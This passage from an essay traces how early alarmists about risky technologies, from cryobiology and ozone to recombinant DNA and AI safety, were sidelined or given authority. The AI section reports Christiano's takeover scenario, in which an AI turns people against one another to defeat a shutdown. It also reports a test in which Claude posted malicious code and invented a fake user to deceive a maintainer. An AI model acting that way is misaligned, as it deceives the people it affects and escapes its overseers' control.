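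Defenders of exclusion can answer that experts often judge an idea correctly before anyone tests it. Grant reviewers do this routinely, and an agency that waited for proof before turning anyone down would run out of money. Smalley may have been right in 2003 that the list of workable reactions was short. On this account, decisions should be judged on what people knew when they made them, so an institution may reasonably pass over someone whose claims look unsound, just as it may reasonably heed a warning that later proves false.

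This view is a good answer when the experts leave the claim open to a later test, as the biologists did with the danger of escaping microbes. It is weaker in the other two cases. Congress removed the instruction to examine molecular manufacturing, although the National Research Council later examined it anyway. The cryobiologists went further and refused to publish experiments because of who had done them.

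The Society for Cryobiology removed its ban in December 2017, and Cryonics (2018) welcomed the change under the headline "Society for Cryobiology No Longer Openly Hostile to Cryonics." But the Society's opinion of the practice had hardly softened. In a new statement, reproduced in an update to Darwin's article, it called storing a body in the hope of revival "an act of speculation or hope, not science." For 35 years, the Society had treated that judgment as grounds for expelling people.

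## The view that there is no general pattern: alarmists who gained authority

Early alarmists may have no typical fate. Institutions may shut some out, promote others and ignore the rest, and people may just write about the exclusions more often. Mike Darwin, for example, wrote a long history of the cryobiologists' ban because he was on the losing side of it. If the Society for Cryobiology had made him a governor, he would have had less reason to write it, and perhaps nobody else would have.

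### How good stories distort the count

Suppose that 100 people raise early alarms about different technologies, and that the institutions built afterward sideline 30 of them. Writers prefer stories about critics whom the experts scorned to stories about former critics who now chair subcommittees, so half of those 30 get a book or a long magazine profile, but only a tenth of the other 70 do. Readers then have 15 published cases of sidelining and 7 of other outcomes. Someone who read all 22 would find sidelining in 68 percent of them, although the true rate among the original 100 is 30 percent.

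The size of the error depends on how much more often writers cover sidelined alarmists than those who gained authority, which here is five times as often. The true odds of sidelining are 30 to 70, so the odds in print are 150 to 70, or 15 to 7. A reader who knew the coverage ratio could calculate the true share from the published one.

| How often writers cover a sidelined alarmist, compared with any other | True share sidelined if the published share is 68% |
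|---|---|
| Half as often | 81% |
| Equally often | 68% |
| Twice as often | 52% |
| Five times as often | 30% |
| Ten times as often | 18% |

The real ratio of alarmists who gained authority to those who were sidelined is unknown. It could be below one, because Nobel laureates attract biographers while a warning that failed completely may have left no record. Still, the cases that people usually cite as examples of sidelining include fewer exclusions than one might expect. Berg ran the conference that grew out of his own warning, Bolin chaired the IPCC, and Hansen kept his laboratory. Signer's case comes close to sidelining, and Drexler's is mixed.

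A fairer count would start from institutions instead of people. A researcher could list every national body that governments created between 1960 and 2000 to control a technology's risks, then search newspapers and hearing records from the ten years before each body opened for people who had warned of those risks. The next step would be to find out where those people were five years after the body opened. Without such a count, the best evidence against a general pattern is the cases where critics plainly gained authority, such as bioethics, the ozone layer and the regulation of recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

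### Theologians and philosophers take over medical ethics

For decades Americans assumed that doctors were the authorities on medical ethics. Muehlhauser describes the rise of bioethics as a transfer of that authority to outsiders. From the 1960s, ethical analysis seemed necessary because of new techniques such as heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Most doctors considered such analysis a distraction from medicine. Scholars from other fields, many of them theologians or philosophers, began working on the questions full time and calling themselves bioethicists. They tended to be more cautious than doctors about new medical techniques. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists had already studied these questions.

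Robert Baker, whose 2013 history of American medical ethics Muehlhauser quotes at length, argues that the medical profession had left the field open to others. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association (AMA) published ethical principles but let each doctor interpret them by his own conscience. It therefore had no authoritative position to negotiate from when legislators and judges wanted answers. Baker compares this to Prohibition, which created an opening for the cola companies.

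Baker's best evidence is a comparison with Europe, where bioethicists became second-tier authorities. Doctors there faced the same new machines and dilemmas, but their medical societies had never given up medical ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any of the major decisions. Britain's National Health Service also left them out when it quietly limited dialysis to younger patients.

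This mostly fits Abbott's account of jurisdiction, in which newcomers do well where no strong profession is equipped to handle a problem. But American medicine was among the strongest professions, and doctors lost control of medical ethics because they didn't want to do the work.

The newcomers also had money from foundations and the federal government. Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center in 1969 with funding from the Rockefeller Foundation and others. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University, in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, was another important early funder. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Fox and Swazey, who thought bioethics would very likely have been "stillborn" without foundations and federal agencies. Muehlhauser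 thinks the funders did the obvious things and got lucky.

In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required one. Doctors had produced no textbook on the subject, so students learned from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by two scholars associated with the Kennedy Institute.

Hospital ethics committees, which help doctors and families with decisions such as whether to withdraw life support, spread even faster. A survey that Baker cites found that 4.3 percent of hospitals with more than 200 beds had one in 1983. The AMA opposed the idea, but a presidential commission published a model bill for setting up committees, and the share of hospitals with one had reached 60 percent by 1985. The second figure may cover a different mix of hospitals, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

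Leon Kass, who trained as a doctor and a biochemist, wrote against in vitro fertilization and human cloning in the early 1970s. Thirty years later he chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics.

However, the bioethics case mainly concerns a group, and the people who gained authority often weren't the ones who had raised the alarm. Henry Beecher, who described 22 ethically dubious experiments in a medical journal in 1966, was a professor of anesthesia at Harvard. Peter Buxtun, who gave the Tuskegee story to the press in 1972, did not become a leading figure in the new field. Muehlhauser also warns that his summary simplifies a complicated history and may be substantially wrong.

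### Rowland and Molina

In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that propelled most spray cans and cooled refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

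Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

Companies that made or used CFCs attacked the theory. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* even suggested that Rowland was working for the KGB.

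The two chemists' research shaped the National Academy of Sciences' 1976 assessment, though neither sat on the panel that wrote it. Early that year they and their colleagues showed that a compound called chlorine nitrate could tie up some of the chlorine, so their own forecast of ozone loss might be too high. The panel delayed its report to account for this. It then upheld the basic theory and estimated that the world would eventually lose about 7 percent of its ozone if companies kept releasing CFCs at the 1973 rate. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

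Molina and Rowland got official roles later. In the early 1980s Molina joined the NASA panel that recommended reaction rates for models of the stratosphere. The work was obscure, but every forecast of ozone loss depended on it. Rowland served on NASA's Ozone Trends Panel, which in 1986 began rechecking decades of measurements. In March 1988 the panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern middle latitudes. Within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would phase them out.

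Governments acted on the warning before the panel confirmed the losses, by signing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs. Robert Watson of NASA led both the Trends Panel and the main international assessments, so Rowland and Molina served on the assessment bodies as working members rather than leaders. In 1995 the two men shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, who had studied how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone.

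The ozone case resembles Colvin's more than Drexler's. Rowland had been the first chairman of Irvine's chemistry department, and other laboratories could measure each step of the reaction he and Molina proposed. Their most determined opponents sold the gases and didn't compete with them for grants. The warning also brought new money to atmospheric research, which gave the profession a reason to welcome it.

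### Critics find a forum in Cambridge

Science for the People had no representative at Asilomar, and molecular biologists dominated the NIH committee that wrote the national rules. But in the summer of 1976, Harvard needed the city's permission to build a P3 laboratory, which gave the group's members a chance to make their case in front of television cameras.

According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the project began quietly. In February 1976 Harvard placed a classified advertisement for a public meeting about its plan to "renovate" space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids," without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to a university meeting. On June 8 the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard." A secretary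 noticed it and passed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

The city council held hearings on June 23 and July 7. Jonathan King, the MIT biologist who had called the idea of a lone left-winger at Asilomar a set-up, now had a much better audience. The Science History Institute's *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) includes recordings in which he compares the NIH guidelines to safety rules written by the tobacco industry. He argued that scientists should choose their own pipettes, but that whether to go ahead with the research was a question of social policy. Maxine Singer, whose 1973 letter had helped start the official process, came to defend the guidelines and said she was surprised to find herself "put among those who are not concerned."

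Many councillors knew almost nothing about genetics, but Scheffler explains that Massachusetts law had long let towns ban anything they judged harmful to public health. The Asilomar organizers had treated safety as a question of laboratory design, while the debate in Cambridge also covered drains and neighbors. Science for the People warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow toward a daycare center. These local concerns gave officials authority over the danger that they could not have claimed over molecular biology.

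Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA work. The council instead voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Scheffler says that it covered all such research in the city, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained at the time that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The magazine's version is more likely to be right, because its writers wanted a broader ban and had reason to notice what the council left out. They also complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides.

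### The citizens' review board

The council also asked for a review board. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why he had recruited Cambridge residents as its nine members. Some people had recommended mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a board of scientists, which he rejected because scientists were already divided over the hazards and he doubted he could find experts without "preconceived views on the subject."

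Sullivan's rule kept King off the board, which the critics had helped create. This is hard to call sidelining, because the rule also excluded their opponents, including Mark Ptashne, the Harvard biologist who had led the defense of the research, and the board heard testimony from members of Science for the People.

One member was closer to the critics. Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists Sheldon Krimsky, who helped direct a program in urban and environmental policy at Tufts University. Scheffler describes him as aligned with Science for the People. Sullivan may not have known this, or may not have thought it mattered. The chairman, the city's health commissioner, gave up his vote over a possible conflict of interest, according to Park and Thacher.

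In January 1977, the board recommended that P3 research go ahead. Its most important addition to the NIH guidelines, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, was that every P3 experiment should use a specially weakened strain of bacteria. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, thought these precautions would have been enough even for P4 experiments. Yet both he and George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate who opposed the research, praised the board's work. Vellucci asked for a 90-day extension of the moratorium and got 30 days.

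The board also wanted the city to monitor laboratory workers' health, and it urged the federal government to extend the NIH guidelines to industry and keep a national register of workers. The city ordinance that followed banned P4 research and created a permanent committee to oversee the universities' biohazard committees. The National Library of Medicine notes that the ordinance required those committees to include laboratory technicians and required safety training for workers. The ordinance also applied to privately funded laboratories in Cambridge, which the NIH guidelines did not cover.

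Some scientists resented the new rules. Baltimore wrote to MIT's provost that the city forbade experiments the NIH allowed, and added, "We need to be cloning now." In response to such complaints, the city's health commissioner suggested that biologists who lacked safe enough organisms for an experiment had a reason to create them. Harvard never used its new laboratory for recombinant DNA, because the NIH had relaxed its guidelines before the laboratory was ready.

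The board gave the critics less than they wanted. It wrote that the controversy raised "profound philosophical issues that extend beyond the scope of our charge," and it considered only public health. Baltimore had set nearly the same limit on the first morning at Asilomar. Park and Thacher regretted that the board didn't ask who would profit from genetic engineering or what people would use it for. They doubted that any citizens' committee could have gone much further without a popular movement behind it.

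King says that for years some colleagues walked past him without a greeting, and that he remained "the black sheep in the biology department" for the rest of his 50 years there. But he kept his post and went on to help other cities write their own rules.

People have since treated Cambridge as a model. Leber quotes the researcher Rae Goodell, who wrote that observers considered the process democratic and the outcome reasonable. For the 250th anniversary of American independence, the historian Luis Campos revisited the hearings in a 2026 *Science* essay, "Recombining Representation." Rice University's summary of the essay, *From recombinant DNA to AI*, opens with a protest sign from the hearings that read "No recombination without representation!" Campos sees familiar questions about who has standing to shape a technology, and the summary applies them to gene editing and artificial intelligence.

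The Cambridge process gave residents less representation than was demanded on the sign. An appointed official picked the nine members by contacting residents he thought suitable, and voters had no say. But the elected council decided whether to adopt the members' recommendations, whereas the participants at Asilomar had approved rules for their own work.

### Why companies came to want the rules

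Biotechnology executives publicly complained about local regulation, and some California companies moved to towns they hoped would leave them alone. But Scheffler finds that companies around Boston ended up preferring the place with the strictest rules.

In 1980, Biogen, which several Harvard and MIT scientists had helped found, wanted an American laboratory. An investor warned that Cambridge's biohazard committee would limit Biogen's work. But the company's scientific advisers insisted on being near the two universities, and officials in neighboring towns were uneasy about the research. A Biogen executive in Geneva concluded that Cambridge had already had its dispute over recombinant DNA, while nobody knew what the neighboring towns would do.

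By then the Cambridge rules had almost lapsed. The city's committee had lost too many members to enforce them, and Biogen's inquiry revealed that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 one. Biogen helped the city write a new ordinance covering large-scale production, though it could have kept quiet and looked for a loophole. The company accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but refused a full public permit review every year because it didn't want to spend millions on a building and then lose permission to use it. The council passed the ordinance eight to one in April 1981, with Vellucci opposed.

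Ptashne's company, the Genetics Institute, first tried places without rules. In early 1981 about 200 people came to discuss its plan for a laboratory in Somerville, next to Cambridge. Ptashne told residents he "would be willing to swallow anything we make in the lab," but they weren't convinced, and the company gave up on the site. It then turned to Boston, where residents of the Mission Hill neighborhood were already fighting a diesel power plant and soon took up the issue of recombinant DNA too. The company still opened a laboratory in Boston but had no room there for manufacturing, so it moved to Cambridge in 1982.

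Money had changed the city's politics as well. Before a vote on its new site, Vellucci privately told the company's chief executive that he wanted the tax revenue and jobs but would "roast" him in public. David Clem, a councillor who had questioned Singer sharply in 1976, later mortgaged his home to help finance a development that leased space to biotechnology companies.

The rules also helped lenders. A biotechnology laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to anything else, so banks worried that a neighborhood protest might leave it empty. Banks and landlords began asking the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had gone through the city's approval process. In the early 1990s an industry group drafted a model ordinance for other towns that resembled Cambridge's. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed rules on recombinant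 DNA. According to Cambridge Day, a local news site, 130 companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge.

Biogen chose Cambridge mainly for its universities, and companies in California grew quickly where rules were looser, so Cambridge's rules did not create the industry by themselves. Scheffler's evidence better supports the narrower claim that, among places close enough to Harvard and MIT, companies preferred one where they knew what the city would require. That evidence still counts against the fear that giving critics authority would drive the research away.

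The critics gained little from this success. Groups that grew out of Science for the People turned to cloning and genetic screening and were largely absent from the later debates over Cambridge's biotechnology companies. No citizens came to object when Biogen applied to build a pilot plant in 1982. King says a journalist once asked him how it felt to have played a key role in developing the industry. He thinks the description was accurate, although at the time he and his allies were upset that the controls were too weak.

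### What the successes have in common

In all three cases, somebody outside the criticized group had legal power and needed advice. Courts and federal commissions turned to bioethicists when the AMA had no position to offer. Congress, regulators and treaty negotiators could act against CFCs whether or not the manufacturers agreed. The Cambridge council could stop a laboratory without asking the NIH.

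The critics also gave those officials something they could use. Bioethicists supplied principles that a hospital committee could apply to a patient. Rowland and Molina described a reaction that other chemists could test. The Cambridge critics raised many questions, but the city acted on those it could address with inspections, weakened bacteria and safety training. It left aside the broader questions about who controls science, as the Asilomar conference had.

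These three successes can't establish a rule that early alarmists gain authority when they have a powerful ally outside the profession and a practical proposal. Even if only one in ten alarmists with these advantages succeeded, someone looking for successes could still find three who had them. To know how much the advantages help, we would also need to count the people who had them and failed. The three cases do refute the claim that professionalization always pushes out a field's critics, since one clear exception is enough.

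Comparisons between similar places are more informative. Baker compares America and Europe, where doctors faced similar dilemmas but only the Americans had left the subject unaddressed. Another useful comparison is between Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Cambridge. In the spring of 1976, Susan Wright and other faculty members challenged the University of Michigan's plans for recombinant DNA research, and more than 600 people attended a two-day forum. Park and Thacher report that the decision on the laboratory stayed with the university, where two faculty committees approved the research almost unanimously, subject to the NIH guidelines. In Cambridge, where the city decided, the research also went ahead, but under stricter rules and a permanent public committee. The comparison is imperfect because Cambridge had a mayor who enjoyed fighting Harvard.

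Drexler's case shows how the proposed rule could fail. He had allies outside chemistry, and his side made a practical request to Congress for a feasibility study, but the request failed in the Senate.

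## Who has shaped AI safety institutions so far

AI's early alarmists have had more success with funders than Drexler did. In the 2000s, a few people warned that machines more intelligent than humans might escape human control. No government office, company team or foundation was responsible for that risk then, but governments, companies and foundations now all pay people to work on it. Some of the early alarmists work at these institutions, and others work outside them.

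### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) under another name in 2000. He first wanted to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as humans at any cognitive task. Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that MIRI's staff came to see that such a system might wipe out humanity, and from 2005 they worked on preventing that. Yudkowsky also helped launch DeepMind, an AGI start-up whose work he came to fear. He introduced its founders to MIRI's main donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor.

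Yudkowsky's warning helped bring about the later institutions. Many prominent researchers say his writings led them to join the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. But his standing weakened in 2015 and 2016, just as large sums arrived. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy started an AI program under Holden Karnofsky. Campos and Schiff say power shifted toward Karnofsky and two researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. These three expected AI to improve gradually enough for people to learn from each system before building the next, while MIRI expected a sudden jump that would leave no time for this. On Weber's account, a founder should lose influence once a cause can pay salaries, but the two sides here also disagreed about the technology.

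In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 while publishing strong reservations about its research, which used mathematical logic to study idealized agents rather than existing AI systems. The next year it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher had praised one of MIRI's results. Open Philanthropy would hardly have raised the grant if it had wanted to shut Yudkowsky out, so it is more accurate to say that he was heard but his views did not prevail.

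MIRI later chose to give up most of its research. In January 2024 it announced that it would focus on communications and policy, because it thought research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) was very unlikely to succeed in time. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a best-selling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. No government institute or AI company is known to have offered Yudkowsky a post or refused him one. Most offers would have been hard for him to accept, because he wants companies to stop building the systems that these institutions exist to test.

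The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Campos and Schiff say that his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the risk from AI much better known, drew largely on ideas from his institute and MIRI. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. According to its closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

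This is the clearest decision against one of the founders, but the philosophers who made it had no responsibility for AI safety. In January 2023 Bostrom apologized for a racist email he wrote in the 1990s. The scandal can't have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier, though it may have affected the final decision. His organization lost its place, as Ruiz's Cable Watch did, but many of its people found work elsewhere. Its AI governance research group had become independent in 2021, and Jade Leung, who had helped found the group, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI institute.

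### Russell and Christiano

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and coauthor of the leading AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the danger of AI in 2013. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics wrote off people worried about such risks as "very fringe." Some researchers dismissed Russell as a representative of older methods that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was replacing. This boundary work did him little harm. He kept his chair, testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and has advised official bodies, though he has not run one.

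Christiano is the clearest example of an early alarmist being absorbed into the field. As a graduate student, he coauthored a 2013 draft paper on logic with Yudkowsky. He later led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The industry he worried about uses RLHF to make chatbots helpful. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that started the group now known as METR, which tests companies' models for dangerous abilities.

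In April 2024 the US government made Christiano head of safety at its new AI Safety Institute. A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported, citing unnamed sources, that some staff at the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, would compromise the agency's objectivity.

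By the fall of 2026 Christiano had left the government and was again heading the Alignment Research Center (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In September he joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, chairs the committee.

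Founders who take a post at an institution often have to defend it in public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) avoided promising to do so. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked outsiders to judge all developers by behavior they could verify. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

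### The warning in Toronto

Two months later, from November 9 to 11, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts with a Canadian charity (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). He told the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" by late 2029 and meaningful risks even within six to twelve months (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia).

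Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions that humans make today. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who tried to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought many people would probably die. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes one way a takeover might happen. An AI could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against one another, so that when a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people couldn't tell whether the AI, the government or a company was to blame.

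Christiano based the warning partly on how companies train their models. Companies reward a model for scoring well, which isn't the same as rewarding it for helping. As an example, he cited a test earlier in the year by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a real software project. According to Field, Claude then created a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable.

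On a podcast the following week, Christiano said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). That is more than double his September estimate, though he had said then that his numbers were subjective and unstable. One reason he gave for changing his mind was that AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He also called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft, which he thought would take at least months. Otherwise, he argued, a company that later slowed down for safety could lose its methods to a rival who would race ahead. He admitted that few people shared this view.

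A seat on the board has not stopped Christiano from speaking out. But he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, and Constantin reports that he didn't say where anyone at the companies stood on a pause. His committee's power over releases may not help him much, because companies improve their algorithms long before they release a model. OpenAI could follow every ruling on releases and still do the research he wants stopped.

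### Hinton and Bengio join late

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. They are not early alarmists, since both raised the alarm in 2023, when MIRI was more than 20 years old and OpenAI already had a safety team. Hinton told the Toronto audience that he and his colleagues had long assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. In the mid-2010s, Bengio thought a few people should study the danger but that other problems were more pressing.

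Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He has influence but doesn't run an institution, and his 2024 Nobel Prize brought his warnings to more people. The British government gave Bengio an official role after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, asking him to chair what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

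Bengio's position resembles Bolin's at the IPCC. The organizers needed someone both governments and working scientists would trust, and chose an eminent researcher. The main difference is that governments didn't approve the text line by line, though they nominated an advisory panel, so the writers had the final word. The January 2025 report lists Hinton and Russell among its senior advisers, along with some prominent skeptics of AI's dangers. Yudkowsky and Bostrom aren't on the list. Nobody has published a decision to leave them out, and a panel that wanted to persuade computer scientists had an obvious reason to prefer computer scientists. But as a result, people who had dismissed or postponed the warning got more official authority than the two men who had done most to spread it.

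Professional standing matters here as well as expertise. Campos and Schiff note that only a minority of people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had a background in technical AI research. Ministers had to judge the argument themselves when Yudkowsky made it, but could rely on Hinton's reputation when he did. Once large neural networks seemed likely to become dangerous, the people who had built them could claim the problem as part of their own field, which fits Abbott's theory well.

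### Safety teams inside companies

Amodei and Christiano each led OpenAI's safety team for a time. They also coauthored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which described the danger as a set of engineering problems that researchers could study with existing systems. One example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. Other researchers could learn to work on such problems without accepting Yudkowsky's forecasts.

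Amodei left OpenAI and started Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team.

Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote on social media that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, later reported that OpenAI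 had never given the team the share of computing power it had promised. Sutskever did not give these reasons and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. He had also voted to fire Altman six months earlier, so safety policy may not have been the only cause of his departure.

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to do similar research. By the definitions used for Ruiz, he kept his place even though his team lost its own. This has happened often enough that one team's closing is weak evidence that companies push out worried people. It is better evidence of what a company will pay for, because when a researcher moves to a competitor, the first company has fewer people left to raise objections.

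Companies can also limit what their safety staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers for unflattering implications. He said most of their comments were about appearances and that researchers avoided projects they expected to have trouble publishing. If this is right, employees who accept a post also accept limits on warning the public. Christiano, as a board member, has not faced the same restriction.

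### The British and American institutes

Britain's institute began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million. The government picked an alarmed outsider to chair it, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published an essay urging companies to slow the race to build "God-like AI." Christiano and Bengio joined the task force's advisory board. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and hired researchers from AI companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Leung had come from OpenAI.

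In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Leung and Irving both stayed. More than a year later, the institute was still studying whether AI systems behave deceptively, as in the test that Christiano described in Toronto.

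The American institute has changed much more. The Biden administration set it up within NIST under Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser. She left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

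In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the center. He left within a week. Officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, according to Washington Post sources cited in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). Nobody has publicly said they objected to his opinions about risk. Burns was too young to count as an early alarmist, but his case shows how a government can exclude someone from AI safety work because of a former employer.

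His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving CAISI without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) names NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head. Сизов says Fall gave no reason for leaving. Also in July, the White House started a program to coordinate work on cybersecurity flaws and did not list CAISI among the participating agencies. In November, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the center still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House.

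Everyone at the center has lost independence, whatever they think about AI risk. Boundary work by rival scientists explains little of this. The White House now supervises the staff directly, so a better explanation is that governments want bodies that answer to them.

### How far money and topics moved from the founders' questions

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has paid for much of the AI safety work outside companies. Campos and Schiff put its grants for reducing AI risk at $330 million by 2023. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, counts more than $205 million since January 2024. The grants have gone to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute as well as to the groups that overtook them in influence.

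In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he stayed until 2021. The grant caused a lasting argument. Critics within the movement say the money helped OpenAI speed up AI progress. Defenders answer that OpenAI could easily have raised it elsewhere and that the grant bought some say over safety. If OpenAI didn't need the grant, the money did little harm, but the influence it bought may not have been worth much.

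The best available figures on how topics in AI safety changed come from a tally of 323 recorded events in the field between 2005 and June 2026, such as new organizations, publications and grants. The tally also includes keyword searches of scientific papers. Each of the main trends it shows needs a correction.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of events concerned with foundations and strategy, the founders' topics | 67% (2005–2013) | 6% (2024–mid-2026) | The first period has only nine events |
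| Grants for AI governance | $0.4 million (2018) | $18.4 million (2023) | Passes over a $55 million grant in 2019 |
| Papers on AI safety | 351 (2021) | 3,813 (2025) | Depends on authors using certain phrases |
| Papers on RLHF and related methods | 25 (2021) | 1,777 (2025) | Includes ordinary product engineering |

The founders' topics accounted for six of the nine events (67 percent) in the first nine years, and about five of the 82 events other than grants (6 percent) in the most recent two and a half. Their share fell because the number of events on other topics grew so much. Some of that growth comes from the method, since the compiler searched the recent years more thoroughly.

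The growth in governance money is even less certain. A comparison that began in 2019 would show governance grants falling, because that year Open Philanthropy promised $55 million over five years to start a policy center at Georgetown University.

The tally also suggests that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. This may be true of recent years, but over the whole period its itemized grants come to about $415 million from philanthropists and $339 million from governments. Many of the government figures are multi-year budgets that ministers announced, not money spent. The tally also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which makes some of its comparisons misleading. For example, it shows only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but Anthropic and DeepMind have done much of that work with their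 own money.

We can still safely conclude that research moved from idealized agents to existing models, but the figures don't show that anyone forced the change. When large language models appeared, researchers could finally run experiments, and companies needed alignment methods to make their products usable. Many people would have switched topics even if no funder had wanted them to.

### Gebru and the researchers on AI ethics

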